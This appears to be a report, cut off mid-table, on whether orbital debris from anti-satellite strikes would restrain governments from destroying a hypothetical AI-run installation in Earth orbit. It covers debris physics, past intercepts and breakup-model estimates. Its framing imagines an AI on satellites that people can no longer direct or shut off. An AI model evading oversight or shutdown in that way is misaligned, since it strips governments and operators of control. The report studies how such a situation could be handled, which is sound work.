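# Orbital debris as a restraint on attacking targets in Earth orbit

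## What is the argument that debris protects targets in orbit?

Orbital debris is human-made material circling the Earth that no longer serves a purpose, such as dead satellites, spent rocket stages, and fragments from explosions and collisions. A weapon that smashes a satellite creates more fragments, any of which may later hit another satellite, including one of the attacker's own. Some analysts expect this risk to hold attackers back. Their reasoning bears on whether debris would stop people who wanted to destroy an AI-controlled installation in Earth orbit, a target no government has yet had to deal with.

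An AI-controlled installation is computing or industrial equipment in orbit that an AI system runs and that people can no longer direct or switch off. None exists, but companies including SpaceX and Google plan to put AI data centres in orbit, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). In *Escape Velocity*, Leicht considers what a government could do if the AI on such satellites stopped responding. On the ground, it could send in troops or cut the power. In orbit, Leicht argues, it would have few options besides trying to shoot down its own industry's satellites or hoping that the company in charge still obeys injunctions. Leicht also thinks that space favours the attacker, since nobody can hide a satellite or put it in a bunker. But even if a satellite is easy to hit, the debris from destroying it might do enough harm to deter an attack.

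### Orbits, speeds and air drag

Low Earth orbit extends up to about 2,000 km above the ground and holds most satellites and most debris. Medium Earth orbit lies above it and includes the GPS satellites, which circle at 20,200 km (Gopalan and Honnappa 2026, *Averting 'Gravity'*). A satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 km above the equator, circles Earth once a day and so stays over the same spot on the ground, which suits television broadcasting.

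A satellite's speed in a circular orbit depends on its height. The speed is √(GM/r), where r is the distance from the Earth's centre and GM, the strength of the Earth's gravity, is about 398,600 km³/s². At an altitude of 550 km, a satellite travels at 7.6 km/s and circles the Earth every 96 minutes. In geostationary orbit it travels at 3.1 km/s, a figure the Secure World Foundation's *The Persistent Problem of Orbital Debris* also gives.

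Two objects in circular orbits at the same height travel equally fast but usually in different directions, and the angle between those directions determines how fast they collide. Every orbit goes round the Earth's centre, so two such orbits in different planes must cross at two points. If the directions of travel differ there by an angle θ, the objects approach each other at 2v sin(θ/2), where v is the speed of each. With v at 7.5 km/s, an angle of 10 degrees gives 1.3 km/s, an angle of 84 degrees gives 10 km/s, and a head-on collision gives 15 km/s. NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on debris puts the average impact speed in low Earth orbit at about 10 km/s and the maximum at about 15 km/s. Geostationary satellites mostly move the same way in nearly the same plane, and a tilt of 15 degrees between two of their orbits produces only 0.8 km/s.

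Even several hundred kilometres up, traces of air slow objects in orbit. A slowed object sinks into denser air, which slows it further. Large surfaces catch more of this air (Fortune, 2025), and solar activity changes its density unpredictably. The air thins so quickly with height that a small increase in altitude can keep debris in orbit much longer. Debris below 600 km normally falls back within several years, according to NASA. At 800 km it often takes centuries, and above 1,000 km it normally takes 1,000 years or more. Near 2,000 km debris can last 100,000 years, according to the debris expert Hugh Lewis in Scientific American's *The battle for the night sky*.

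The catalogue of objects in orbit shows the effect of drag clearly. On 26 November 2026, Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026) listed 14,770 working satellites in the lower part of low Earth orbit and just 32 catalogued pieces of debris. In the upper part it listed 1,504 working satellites and 9,166 pieces. Most operators, in other words, fly where the air clears debris fastest, with a long-lived stock of it overhead. (The catalogue leaves out fragments too small to follow, so the lower region is less clean than the 32 suggests.)

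### What an impact does

The energy of an impact is half the mass times the square of the speed. For a 1 kg fragment at 10 km/s:

½ × 1 kg × (10,000 m/s)² = 50,000,000 joules, or 50 megajoules.

A 40-tonne lorry would have to travel at 180 km/h to carry as much energy. Much smaller pieces are dangerous too. NASA's *What Is Orbital Debris?* compares being hit by a piece less than half an inch across, at about six miles per second, to being hit by a bowling ball at 300 miles per hour.

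At these speeds, two objects pass through each other faster than shock waves can travel through them, according to The Aerospace Corporation's *Space Debris 101*. The shock waves then shatter both objects and push the fragments in different directions. The push changes each fragment's speed and therefore its orbit. At an altitude of 790 km, an extra 100 metres per second along the direction of travel raises the far side of the orbit by nearly 400 km, and a push backwards lowers it. Debris from one event can therefore reach satellites that were nowhere near it. In 2009, a working Iridium communications satellite and a dead Russian satellite collided at 790 km, and the fragments spread to altitudes between 200 and 1,700 km, as *Space Sustainability* (2026) recounts.

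A catastrophic collision is one with enough energy to break the whole target into fragments. According to a rule of thumb from the Australian Space Academy, this generally happens when the impactor has more than a thousandth of the target's mass. At 10 km/s, that is about 50 joules per gram of target, so a 1 kg fragment is roughly enough to break up a one-tonne satellite. A less energetic collision leaves the satellite in one piece but may still end its mission.

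Two size classes matter most for operators. A trackable fragment, usually 10 cm or more across, is large enough for ground sensors to follow, and a satellite with working thrusters can move out of its way. A lethal untracked fragment, of roughly 1 to 10 cm, can disable a satellite but is generally too small to follow. The European Space Agency, ESA (2026), estimates the numbers from a statistical model, with February 2026 as the reference date:

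| Size | Estimated number in Earth orbit | Followed from the ground? | What a hit can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 cm | 68,450, including working satellites | Mostly | Break up a whole satellite |
| 1 to 10 cm | 1.5 million | Generally not | Disable a satellite |
| 1 mm to 1 cm | 230 million | No | Pierce a fuel tank or another critical part |

Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note its publisher describes as rough, attributes more than 95% of mission-ending collisions to pieces between about 1 mm and 1 cm. NASA likewise ranks millimetre-sized debris as the greatest mission-ending penetration risk for most robotic spacecraft in low Earth orbit. These small pieces pose the greatest risk because they far outnumber larger ones. The International Space Station's shields normally withstand pieces up to 1 cm, but it is the most heavily shielded spacecraft ever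 flown.

Counts of tracked objects are more reliable than the model's estimates, though they vary with the catalogue. ESA listed about 47,360 tracked objects on 2 November 2026, while Jonathan's Space Pages listed 35,163 later that month. ESA uses Russian as well as American tracking data, which probably explains much of the gap. ESA counts about 15,800 working satellites, and Jonathan's Space Pages counts 17,316. Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, accounts for 11,177 of the 17,316, or nearly two-thirds.

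### The weapons

A kinetic anti-satellite weapon destroys a satellite by hitting it. A direct-ascent weapon flies up from the Earth, while a co-orbital weapon attacks from its own orbit. The direct-ascent kind closely resembles a missile interceptor, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* explains. A booster carries a kill vehicle, a small craft with sensors, to the right height and releases it. The kill vehicle then homes in on the target and rams it. It needs no explosive because it hits fast enough to destroy the target.

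Satellites are in some ways easier to hit than missiles because they follow predictable paths, can manoeuvre only a little, and can be attacked at a moment the shooter chooses. A missile that can carry a load 2,000 km across the ground can lift it to an altitude of about 1,000 km, so existing interceptors can reach much of low Earth orbit. Medium orbit is harder to reach, and no state has publicly acknowledged a direct-ascent weapon that can reach geostationary orbit. China, India, Russia and the United States have each destroyed one of their own satellites in a test, but no state has used such a weapon on another state's satellite. China's test in 2007 and Russia's in 2021 left particularly large clouds of debris.

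### Four premises

Self-deterrence means holding back from an attack because its direct effects would harm the attacker, whether or not anyone retaliates. Fear of retaliation is a separate restraint, since it could stop an attacker even if the attack left no debris.

The claim that debris protects a target is a claim about self-deterrence, and it rests on four premises:

1. A strike that destroys the target makes a large amount of debris.
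2. The debris stays in orbit for a long time.
3. The debris harms the attacker.
4. The attacker cares enough about that harm to hold back.

The argument needs all four, and each can fail while the other three hold.

How much debris a strike makes depends on the method and the target. Jamming, hacking or dazzling a satellite, which the Lowy Institute lists among the likely wartime threats to orbital data centres, need not break anything apart. By the thousandth-of-the-mass rule, a 50 kg kill vehicle at 10 km/s could shatter a target of up to about 50 tonnes, but it might only punch a hole in a much heavier structure, producing far fewer fragments. Gopalan and Honnappa point out that to deny the service of a constellation, a group of satellites working as one system, an attacker must disable a large share of them or sever their links to the ground. Severing the links would not stop an AI that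 runs on board, and smashing the satellites one by one would add debris each time.

How long debris lasts depends largely on altitude. Leicht expects orbital data centres to fly at 500 to 600 km, where most fragments would fall within several years, except those the impact threw upwards. The Federation of American Scientists calls the effects of a destructive test "permanent", which is nearly true at 1,000 km but wrong at 500 km. Several years is still a long time for an operator, since Forethought puts the life of a current Starlink satellite at five years. Even debris from a low strike could therefore affect most of a generation of satellites. The damage would last longer if the strike helped to set off a Kessler cascade, in which collisions create fragments faster than drag removes them, and those fragments cause more collisions. ESA (2026), in its annual report on the space environment,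 warns that present trends could lead to a cascade over the coming centuries.

The third premise is that debris would harm the attacker, because fragments hit satellites regardless of who owns them. The Lowy Institute observes that an attack on an orbital data centre could threaten unrelated satellites for years, unlike an attack on a data centre on the ground. But a state with a handful of satellites has little to lose in low Earth orbit compared with the United States, home of Starlink. The Federation of American Scientists replies that even such a state could alienate allies who depend on space. That would harm the attacker too, but only politically and through its allies' reaction.

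According to Forethought's analysis, by far the greatest harm debris would do to an attacker is the loss of its satellites, which provide communications, images and warnings. The attacker could still reach space. Forethought estimates that a rocket on its way beyond Earth orbit spends about eight minutes in the crowded zone, where a satellite stays for years, and that at present debris levels about one launch in two million would end in a fatal hit. Striking massive objects already in orbit could make launches somewhat riskier and more expensive.

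Whether that fear is enough depends on what the attacker stands to lose by not firing. Some historical evidence supports the idea that states restrain themselves to keep space usable. *Space Security* cites the scholar James Clay Moltz, who describes how the United States and the Soviet Union gradually accepted limits on weapons in return for safe access to space for reconnaissance, early warning, weather forecasting and civilian uses. Both governments were protecting services they expected to keep using. But a government that believed an AI in orbit threatened it with something worse than the loss of its satellites could accept that a strike would create a lot of debris, which would last for decades and harm its own satellites, and still decide to fire.

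## What did past satellite intercepts leave behind?

Past intercepts can test three of the argument's premises: that a strike makes a lot of debris, that the debris lasts, and that it harms the attacker. Five are well documented. The United States destroyed the Solwind satellite in 1985 and USA-193 in 2008, China destroyed Fengyun-1C in 2007, India destroyed Microsat-R in 2019, and Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408 in 2021. China tested another weapon in orbit in October 2026, but the test made no debris, according to The Straits Times' *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026). The target was a missile launched from Earth, according to AsiaOne's *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026).

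### Five clouds of debris

Solwind was an ageing solar observatory. An F-15 fighter launched a two-stage missile, which released a small homing vehicle that hit the satellite at 7 km/s. The four later interceptors were launched from the ground, except the one that hit USA-193, which was launched from a ship. USA-193 was a reconnaissance satellite that had failed soon after launch, and the United States justified the strike by the risk that its 450 kg of toxic fuel would reach the ground. The other targets were a defunct Chinese weather satellite, an Indian satellite built to be shot at, and a Soviet electronic-intelligence satellite that had not worked for decades.

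*The short-term effects of the Cosmos 1408 fragmentation* (Pardini and Anselmo, 2023), which also reviews earlier destructive tests, is the source for most of the figures below. *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (Lewis and Kessler, 2025) supplies some of the masses and altitudes. The eleven-month figure for Cosmos 1408 comes from an October 2022 update to a 2021 CircleID article. The figures for what remains in 2026 come from Gopalan and Honnappa for Fengyun-1C and from Orbital Radar, a private tracking site, for Cosmos 1408.

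| Target | State and date | Mass | Altitude | Catalogued pieces | How fast they fell | Left in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solwind | US, 1985 | 850 kg | 525 km | 285 | Nearly all within 12 years, the last in 2004 | 0 |
| Fengyun-1C | China, 2007 | 750–880 kg | about 860 km | over 3,500 | 20% in 15 years | about 2,100 |
| USA-193 | US, 2008 | about 2,400 kg | 249 km | 175 | Most within a few months, the last in October 2009 | 0 |
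| Microsat-R | India, 2019 | 740 kg | about 275 km | 130 | 69% in six months, the last in June 2022 | 0 |
| Cosmos 1408 | Russia, 2021 | about 1,750 kg | 480 km | about 1,780 | 54% in seven months, 63% in eleven | about 3 |

The sources disagree on some details. Lewis and Kessler say every piece of Solwind came down within about 15 years, but Pardini and Anselmo date the last reentry to 2004, 19 years after the intercept. Very few pieces lasted that long. Of 234 that Kessler and Anz-Meador tracked for their 2001 study of debris growth, eight were still in orbit in January 1998. *Investigating the risks of debris-generating ASAT tests in the presence of megaconstellations* (2021) gives Cosmos 1408 a mass of 2,200 kg. Orbital Radar still lists eight pieces from the Indian test, although Pardini and Anselmo report that the last one fell in 2022, so its count of three for Cosmos 1408 probably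 means "almost none" rather than exactly three.

The fragment counts are also less comparable than they look. Radars have improved since 1985, and the Cosmos 1408 count includes several hundred pieces smaller than 10 cm, the usual limit for tracking, along with about 1,300 larger ones. Counts from the low intercepts probably miss many pieces that fell from 250 km before anyone could catalogue them. Cataloguing also takes years, and NASA was still adding pieces of Fengyun-1C in 2022. Some of the Chinese debris may have come from the weapon itself, because Lewis and Kessler estimate that the kill vehicle weighed 600 kg, nearly as much as its target, compared with about 16 kg for the one that hit Solwind.

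Intercepts also leave many more fragments that are too small to track. Pardini and Anselmo estimate that the Cosmos 1408 intercept produced about 60,000 pieces larger than 1 cm, or 34 for every catalogued piece. Most of these are untracked but large enough to be lethal to a satellite.

Weapons that explode near their target leave debris of their own. Between 1968 and 1982 the Soviet Union tested co-orbital craft that approached a target satellite and exploded beside it. Pardini and Anselmo count 916 catalogued pieces from that programme, 730 from the weapons and 186 from the targets. In June 2022, four decades after the last test, 409 pieces were still in orbit.

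The four states' tests have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris in total, of which 2,773 remain in orbit, according to Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*. About three-quarters of the pieces still in orbit came from Fengyun-1C.

### Why altitude matters more than the number of pieces

USA-193 was the heaviest of the five targets, with about three times the mass of Fengyun-1C, but all its catalogued debris had left orbit within 20 months. Most of the Fengyun-1C debris is still in orbit after almost 20 years.

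The difference comes from air drag. Radars had tracked the Solwind fragments nearly all the way down, so Kessler and Anz-Meador used them as a natural experiment. They reasoned that the same fragments at another altitude would fall in the same pattern, but faster or slower in proportion to the density of the air. In a standard textbook model of the atmosphere, the air at Solwind's altitude of 525 km is roughly 60 times as dense as at Fengyun-1C's altitude of 860 km. A fragment that lasted three years at the lower altitude would therefore last nearly two centuries at the higher one.

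Debris can be measured in piece-years, the sum of the years each piece spends in orbit. If the number of pieces fell in a straight line between published counts, the debris from China's destruction of Fengyun-1C had accumulated about 60,000 piece-years by late 2026. The total for Cosmos 1408, which Russia destroyed, is about 1,500, based on Pardini and Anselmo's forecast that at least 95% of the pieces would be down after two years. China's test made twice as many catalogued pieces as Russia's but has so far produced 40 times as many piece-years, and its remaining debris adds as many every nine months as the Russian debris did in total.

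Altitude also affects which orbits the debris reaches. In the Solwind data, orbits near the height of the breakup were the most affected. Few pieces went much higher, and those that sank passed quickly through the denser air below. But pieces from a high cloud keep sinking through every lower orbit for as long as the cloud lasts. In Pardini and Anselmo's comparison, a Starlink satellite at 547 km in June 2022 faced about as many tracked pieces from Fengyun-1C as from Cosmos 1408. Russia had destroyed Cosmos 1408 seven months earlier, 70 km below that height, while China had destroyed Fengyun-1C 15 years earlier, more than 300 km above it.

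It is hard to predict how long a debris cloud will last. On the day of the Russian test, U.S. Space Command described the debris as long-lasting in *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021). LeoLabs, a company that tracks objects by radar, expected most of the pieces thrown into lower orbits to come down over five years, and those thrown higher to take much longer, potentially decades. Nearly two-thirds of the catalogued pieces came down within a year. Liou's *An Analysis of the FY-1C, Iridium 33, and Cosmos 2251 Fragments* reported that almost 5,000 of the 5,579 pieces catalogued from the Fengyun-1C test and the 2009 Iridium collision combined were still in orbit in January 2013. About 700 Fengyun-1C pieces fell in the first 15 years after the test, and roughly another 700 fell in the four years to 2026. The most likely reason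 for the faster rate is that the Sun was unusually active in those four years, which thickens the upper atmosphere.

An attacker can be confident that debris from a strike at 250 km will be gone soon and that debris from a strike at 860 km will not. Around 500 km, how long the debris lasts depends partly on solar activity.

### The space stations

Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408 about 60 km above the orbit of the International Space Station. The station's crew of four Americans, two Russians and a German had to take shelter several times, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian ASAT Test Creates Massive Debris*. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that the Russian foreign ministry maintained the debris posed no threat.

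Pardini and Anselmo measured the threat in the peer-reviewed journal *Acta Astronautica*. Their software uses the orbit of every catalogued object to calculate the flux, which is the number of objects that would pass through a square metre of a spacecraft's path in a year. They ran it on the catalogue from just before the test and on five later catalogues, up to June 2022.

Over the first six months, the Cosmos 1408 debris raised the flux on the International Space Station by nearly 90% on average, and on China's Tiangong station, which flies a little lower, by almost 75%. The danger varied as the stations' orbital planes turned relative to that of the debris. In mid-May 2022 the International Space Station was meeting the fragments almost head-on, at an average of 14 km/s, and they made up more than half of all the tracked objects crossing its path. A month earlier, when the planes were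 aligned more favourably, the average speed was under 6 km/s.

These increases were large, but the risk remained small. The flux on the International Space Station peaked at 5.5 tracked objects a year per million square metres, up from 2.4 before the test. At that peak rate, a structure that presented 1,000 square metres and never manoeuvred to avoid debris would collide with a tracked object about once every 180 years.

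The International Space Station manoeuvred to avoid Cosmos 1408 fragments on 16 June and 25 October 2022. Fengyun-1C debris caused three of the station's 30 avoidance manoeuvres between 1999 and the end of 2021, and another in November 2024, almost 18 years after the Chinese test. The station had made 41 avoidance manoeuvres in total by the end of April 2025, according to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025).

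### Starlink and other constellations

Starlink already faced more debris than the stations did, so the relative increase was smaller. Pardini and Anselmo estimate that the flux of tracked objects at Starlink's altitude rose by 35% immediately after the strike, and that the increase was down to 9% after seven months. The increase averaged about 20% over the first six months, but satellites in orbital planes that ran against the debris met about four times as much of it as those in planes that ran with it.

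SpaceX's reports fit this estimate. Its satellites dodge whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 100,000, which is ten times stricter than the usual industry threshold of 1 in 10,000. From December 2021 to May 2022 they made 6,873 avoidance manoeuvres, and more than 1,700, or about a quarter, were to avoid pieces of Cosmos 1408. Starlink had roughly 2,000 working satellites at the time, so each made on average less than one extra manoeuvre in six months. Pardini and Anselmo call the effect on operations impressive but conclude that Starlink's avoidance system coped.

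Suppose that none of the satellites had dodged. Over the first seven months, the tracked debris from Cosmos 1408 crossed Starlink's orbits at an average rate of about one piece a year per million square metres. If 2,000 satellites each presented 20 square metres, the expected number of collisions would be:

1 per million m² per year × 0.04 million m² × 0.6 years ≈ 0.02.

The 1,700 manoeuvres imply a similar figure. If each avoided a collision risk of at least 1 in 100,000, together they reduced the expected number of collisions by at least 0.017. Even without any avoidance, tracked fragments from one strike on a satellite of under two tonnes would therefore have had perhaps a 2% chance of destroying a satellite in the world's largest constellation.

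The debris caused more trouble for satellites that photograph the Earth. Many of them use orbits whose planes turn eastwards by about one degree a day, so that they pass over each place at the same local time. The plane of the Cosmos 1408 debris was turning westwards at about the same rate, so the planes lined up roughly every 180 days. When they did, the satellites and the debris were travelling in opposite directions, because the satellites' orbits are tilted about 98 degrees to the equator and the debris's about 83, which add up to roughly 180 degrees. Operators called the resulting bursts of close approaches "squalls".

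The economist Rao (2024), in *Close Encounters of the LEO Kind*, measured these squalls with a public service that predicts every pass within 5 km between tracked objects. The study covers about 6,600 satellites from six months before the test to a year after it. At the peak in April 2022, the satellites that had been passing close to Cosmos 1408 before its destruction each received over 400 extra alerts in one day. The service looks a week ahead and recalculates three times a day, so this figure probably counts many passes more than once. An alert also doesn't normally lead to a manoeuvre. Rao infers from the same public data that Starlink made over two million avoidance manoeuvres in 18 months, about 100 times the rate SpaceX reported. The number of alerts is therefore a poor measure of how often satellites were in danger, though it is a fair measure of how much there was to check.

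Press reports of near misses call for similar caution. The Independent's *Russian space debris that ‘endangered’ ISS keeps almost crashing into Starlink satellites* describes about 6,000 close approaches, based on an analysis by the company COMSPOC. The sub-heading puts the distance at 10 metres, but the article defines a close approach as 10 kilometres, which is far more plausible for so many approaches.

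Checking the warnings still took work. In October 2022, when most of the debris from Cosmos 1408 had already fallen, the US unit that tracks debris was sending out 300,000 warnings a day, about 53,000 of which concerned Cosmos 1408, according to CircleID. Operators of large fleets such as Starlink use software to sort the warnings, but operators who decide by hand had to look through many more of them to find the few that mattered.

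### Damage, and the cost of avoiding it

Nearly all the harm on record from the five intercepts came from avoiding debris, which used fuel and staff time, interrupted work and sent crews to shelter. Rao found no satellite that collided with a tracked piece of Cosmos 1408. The best-known suspected hit by Fengyun-1C debris involved BLITS, a small Russian satellite whose orbit and spin changed abruptly in January 2013. Analysts first suspected a Fengyun-1C fragment because one had passed at almost the same moment, but its predicted path was about 3 km away, and the cause remains uncertain.

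Rao notes that a fragment too small to track may have struck a satellite without the operator making it public, so the absence of confirmed hits does not prove that there were none. The calculation for Starlink suggests that this is a serious possibility. Counting only tracked pieces, the expected number of hits in seven months is 0.02. There were 34 pieces over 1 cm for every tracked one, and including them raises the expected number to about 0.8, if the small pieces spread and fell as the large ones did. The true figure was probably lower because small pieces generally fall faster, and a hole in a solar panel need not end a mission. But no satellite could have dodged the untracked pieces, and an operator that lost one satellite out of 2,000 might never learn why.

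Russia is the clearest case of a country affected by debris from its own test. Two of its cosmonauts took shelter from the debris aboard the International Space Station, where about half the modules are Russian, and the station later had to move twice to avoid it. The same debris markedly raised the risk to China's space station and its crew for months. There is no well-documented case of Fengyun-1C fragments forcing a Chinese spacecraft to manoeuvre, but such cases could easily have gone unpublished, since the debris crosses the paths of China's many satellites in low orbits. NASA calculates that the Chinese test and the 2009 collision together more than doubled the number of catalogued objects below 1,000 km.

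These tests support only a weak form of the premise that debris harms the attacker. Each state that ran a test exposed its own spacecraft to some extra risk, but none is known to have lost a satellite to debris from its own test, and the harm they did suffer was small compared with the value of a military target. For debris to deter an attack, the expected strike or series of strikes would have to do much more harm than these tests did.

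### How a wartime attack would differ

Each test took place in peacetime and destroyed one satellite of at most about 2.4 tonnes. The tester owned the target and chose the altitude and time of the intercept. Four of the five intercepts were at 525 km or lower, so among these tests only Fengyun-1C provides evidence on long-lived debris.

The avoidance system also kept working because these intercepts happened in peacetime. The United States tracked the fragments and shared their orbits, and operators had the time and communications to respond. In a war, a government might withhold the data or lose the radars that supply it. This would hardly matter after a single strike like the Russian one, which would cause an expected 0.02 collisions with tracked pieces even if no operator tried to avoid them. A hundred such clouds at once would raise that to about two, and would cause many more collisions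 with untracked pieces.

Those figures are for the constellation of 2022. Starlink now has more than five times as many satellites, and Gopalan and Honnappa report that SpaceX is moving many of them lower, which brings them closer to the height of the Russian strike. Debris from the same test today would have far more satellites in its path.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the size of the target. The International Space Station has a mass of more than 400 tonnes, over 150 times that of USA-193, and no state has ever fired at anything like it. The five intercepts do not show whether a kill vehicle would shatter such a structure or only punch a hole in it.

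## How much damage would one strike on a large installation do to other satellites?

Analysts have no intercept of a large structure to go by, so they have to estimate the damage with a model. The standard one is a short formula that NASA fitted to a few laboratory tests and one real intercept. It implies that shattering a 3-tonne satellite at an altitude of about 550 km would at first cause about 40 impacts a year across a fleet of 10,000 satellites, though many of those impacts would do little harm. For a 500-tonne structure, the figure could be from about 60 to about 1,900 impacts a year, depending mainly on whether the whole structure shatters.

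### The breakup formula

Johnson, Krisko and colleagues (2001), in *NASA's new breakup model of evolve 4.0*, set out the model. The number of fragments of at least a given size from a collision is

N = 0.1 × M^0.75 × L^−1.71,

where M is the mass involved in kilograms and L is the size in metres, measured as the average of a fragment's length, width and depth. Krisko restated the formula in a NASA newsletter in 2011 and gave its range as 1 mm to about 1 m. Ten times the mass produces only 5.6 times as many fragments, but a size limit ten times smaller takes in 51 times as many.

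If the collision is catastrophic, M is the combined mass of the two objects. If it isn't, only part of the target breaks up, and M is the projectile's mass multiplied by the square of its speed in kilometres per second.

A target shatters when the impact energy reaches about 40 joules per gram of its mass. *Investigation and Comparison between New Satellite Impact Test Results and NASA Standard Breakup Model*, by Sakuraba, Tsuruda and colleagues, confirms this threshold, though another of the model's creators is among its co-authors. A gram of projectile at 10 km/s carries 50,000 joules, enough to shatter 1,250 grams of target. Lewis and Kessler also use this ratio of 1,250, which makes targets slightly easier to shatter than the thousandth-of-the-mass rule does. At 7 km/s, the ratio drops to about 600.

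The threshold held when Sakuraba and colleagues fired one aluminium ball at each of two identical 740-gram satellites. One ball weighed 4 grams and travelled at 4.4 km/s, and the other weighed 40 grams and travelled at 1.5 km/s. Both delivered about 55 joules per gram of satellite, and both satellites broke up completely.

However, NASA fitted the formula to six impacts on small targets: two on pieces of simulated spacecraft wall, three on targets of 26 to 34.5 kg, and one on the 850 kg Solwind satellite, intercepted in 1985.

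### A 3,000 kg satellite

At 10 km/s, a projectile of just 2.4 kg has enough energy to shatter a satellite of 3,000 kg. Even the 16 kg vehicle that hit Solwind would have energy to spare. Leaving out the weapon's own mass, the formula gives:

- over 10 cm: 0.1 × 3,000^0.75 × 0.1^−1.71 ≈ 2,100 fragments
- over 1 cm: 0.1 × 3,000^0.75 × 0.01^−1.71 ≈ 107,000 fragments

Comparing predictions with real breakups shows how far such figures can be trusted. The predictions below use masses from Lewis and Kessler, with the weapon's mass included for Solwind and Fengyun-1C.

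| Breakup | Mass in the formula | Predicted pieces over 10 cm | Catalogued pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solwind, 1985 | 866 kg | 820 | 285 |
| Fengyun-1C, 2007 | 1,350 kg | 1,140 | 3,536 |
| Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, 2009 | 1,600 kg | 1,300 | 2,375 |
| Cosmos 1408, 2021 | 1,750 kg | 1,390 | about 1,780, of which 1,300 over 10 cm |

The formula fits Cosmos 1408 well, but it predicts about three times as many fragments as were tracked from Solwind and only about a third as many as were tracked from Fengyun-1C. Fewer Solwind fragments were tracked probably because radars were weaker in 1985. The error for Fengyun-1C is harder to explain. Leaving out the weapon's mass lowers that prediction to about 740 fragments, just over a fifth of the number tracked.

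Part of the explanation may be that radars catalogued Fengyun-1C fragments smaller than 10 cm. With a 5 cm limit, the formula would predict about 3,700 fragments, close to the actual count. The recorded sizes can't settle this because, as Lewis and Kessler warn, radar-based estimates may understate the size of fragments of around 10 cm and larger by up to half. The energy of the impact may also have contributed. A 600 kg weapon at 9 km/s delivers about 32,000 joules per gram to a 750 kg satellite, 800 times the threshold, and the formula doesn't include energy beyond the threshold.

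Modern construction is another source of error. When US researchers destroyed DebriSat, a 56 kg mock-up of a modern satellite, in a laboratory, it produced more than 200,000 fragments over 2 mm, while the formula predicts 85,000. NASA and the US Department of Defense are using the results to update their breakup models (Cowardin, Matney and colleagues, 2025, *DebriSat Updates via NASA's SSBM and DOD's IMPACT Breakup Models*). For a target of a few tonnes, the current formula's prediction could easily be three times too high or too low.

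### A 500-tonne structure

At 10 km/s, a projectile can shatter a structure 1,250 times its own mass, so a 500-tonne structure would take a projectile of about 400 kg. At 7 km/s it would take about 800 kg. Weapons of this size may already exist. At its estimated mass and speed, the Chinese kill vehicle used in 2007 had enough energy to deliver the 40 joules per gram needed to shatter a target of about 600 tonnes.

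The formula gives very different results on the two sides of the threshold:

| Impact at 10 km/s | Mass in the formula | Over 10 cm | Over 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg projectile, part of the structure breaks | 5,000 kg | 3,000 | 156,000 |
| 390 kg projectile, part of the structure breaks | 39,000 kg | 14,000 | 730,000 |
| 400 kg projectile, whole structure shatters | 500,400 kg | 96,000 | 4.9 million |

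The sevenfold jump in debris from an extra 10 kg of projectile is an artifact of the model, which switches abruptly from one rule for M to the other. In a real structure, the amount of debris would presumably rise more gradually with projectile mass. The last row also applies the formula to a target almost 600 times heavier than any on which the formula is based.

If the last row is even roughly right, then by ESA's estimates one strike could more than double the number of objects over 10 cm in Earth orbit and more than quadruple the number between 1 and 10 cm.

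The number of fragments grows more slowly than the mass of the object, so the same 500 tonnes would make more debris if it were divided among separate satellites. Shattering 167 satellites of 3,000 kg each would produce about 350,000 pieces over 10 cm, 3.6 times as many as shattering the single structure, but it would take 167 successful strikes.

### Panels and radiators

A large installation in orbit would probably consist mostly of solar panels and radiators, which break up differently from a compact satellite. In a compact satellite, the first wall breaks up the projectile, and the pieces tear through the equipment behind it. A thin panel has only open space behind it, so a heavy projectile punches through and keeps most of its energy.

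*The Environmental Impact of Collisions with Large Space Structures*, by De Marchi, Campbell and colleagues, studies this problem for solar power satellites, which would collect sunlight in space for use on Earth. One proposed design is a reflector about a kilometre across, made of a membrane a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. The team simulated aluminium balls hitting such a membrane at 10 km/s. Balls of 7 mm or less broke up at least partly, while a 10 mm ball came through with mostly superficial damage. A kill vehicle is far larger and would pass through the membrane almost undamaged.

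According to the paper, the NASA model isn't designed for very large structures and usually overestimates millimetre-sized debris. *A New Charateristich Length Debris Distribution Model for In-Space Collision Events* (Olivieri and Francesconi, 2024) adds that the model doesn't account for glancing impacts and may need a correction for how much of the satellite is involved in the collision.

For projectiles less than a metre wide, De Marchi and colleagues assume that the impact involves a section of the structure ten times as wide as the projectile. SpaceX has said its planned data-centre satellites would each have a mass of 3,000 kg and an area of 800 square metres, which is 3.75 kg per square metre if the mass were spread evenly. A projectile nearly a metre wide would then involve a circle about 10 metres across, with a mass of roughly 300 kg. For that mass, the NASA formula gives about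 370 pieces over 10 cm, compared with 2,100 for the whole satellite. Real satellites concentrate much of their mass in a central body, so a hit there would produce more debris than a hit on a panel.

The same reasoning applies to a 500-tonne structure built from modules joined by trusses. A 50 kg projectile at 10 km/s has easily enough energy to shatter one compact 20-tonne module. If it did so and left the rest intact, the formula would give about 8,600 pieces over 10 cm and 440,000 over 1 cm. That is nearly three times the table's estimate for a partial breakup, but less than a tenth of the estimate for shattering the whole structure.

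### How long the fragments would stay up

Air drag shrinks a nearly circular orbit at a rate that Lewis and Kessler give as

da/dt = a ρ C_D V (A/m),

where a is the distance from the Earth's centre, ρ is the density of the air, C_D is a drag coefficient of about 2.2, V is the orbital speed, and A/m is the fragment's area divided by its mass. At 500 km, a standard textbook atmosphere has a density of about 7 × 10⁻¹³ kg per cubic metre. A fragment with 0.1 square metres of area per kilogram then sinks about 700 metres a day at first.

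Small fragments have more area for their mass, so they fall sooner. In the NASA model, as Sakuraba and colleagues set it out, a typical 1 cm fragment has about 0.5 square metres per kilogram and a typical 7 cm fragment has 0.1. For fragments heavy enough to shatter another satellite, Lewis and Kessler use an average of about 0.01. Adding up the drag on the way down gives these approximate lifetimes at average solar activity:

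| Starting height | 1 cm fragment | 7 cm fragment | Heavy fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km | less than a day | 2 days | 3 weeks |
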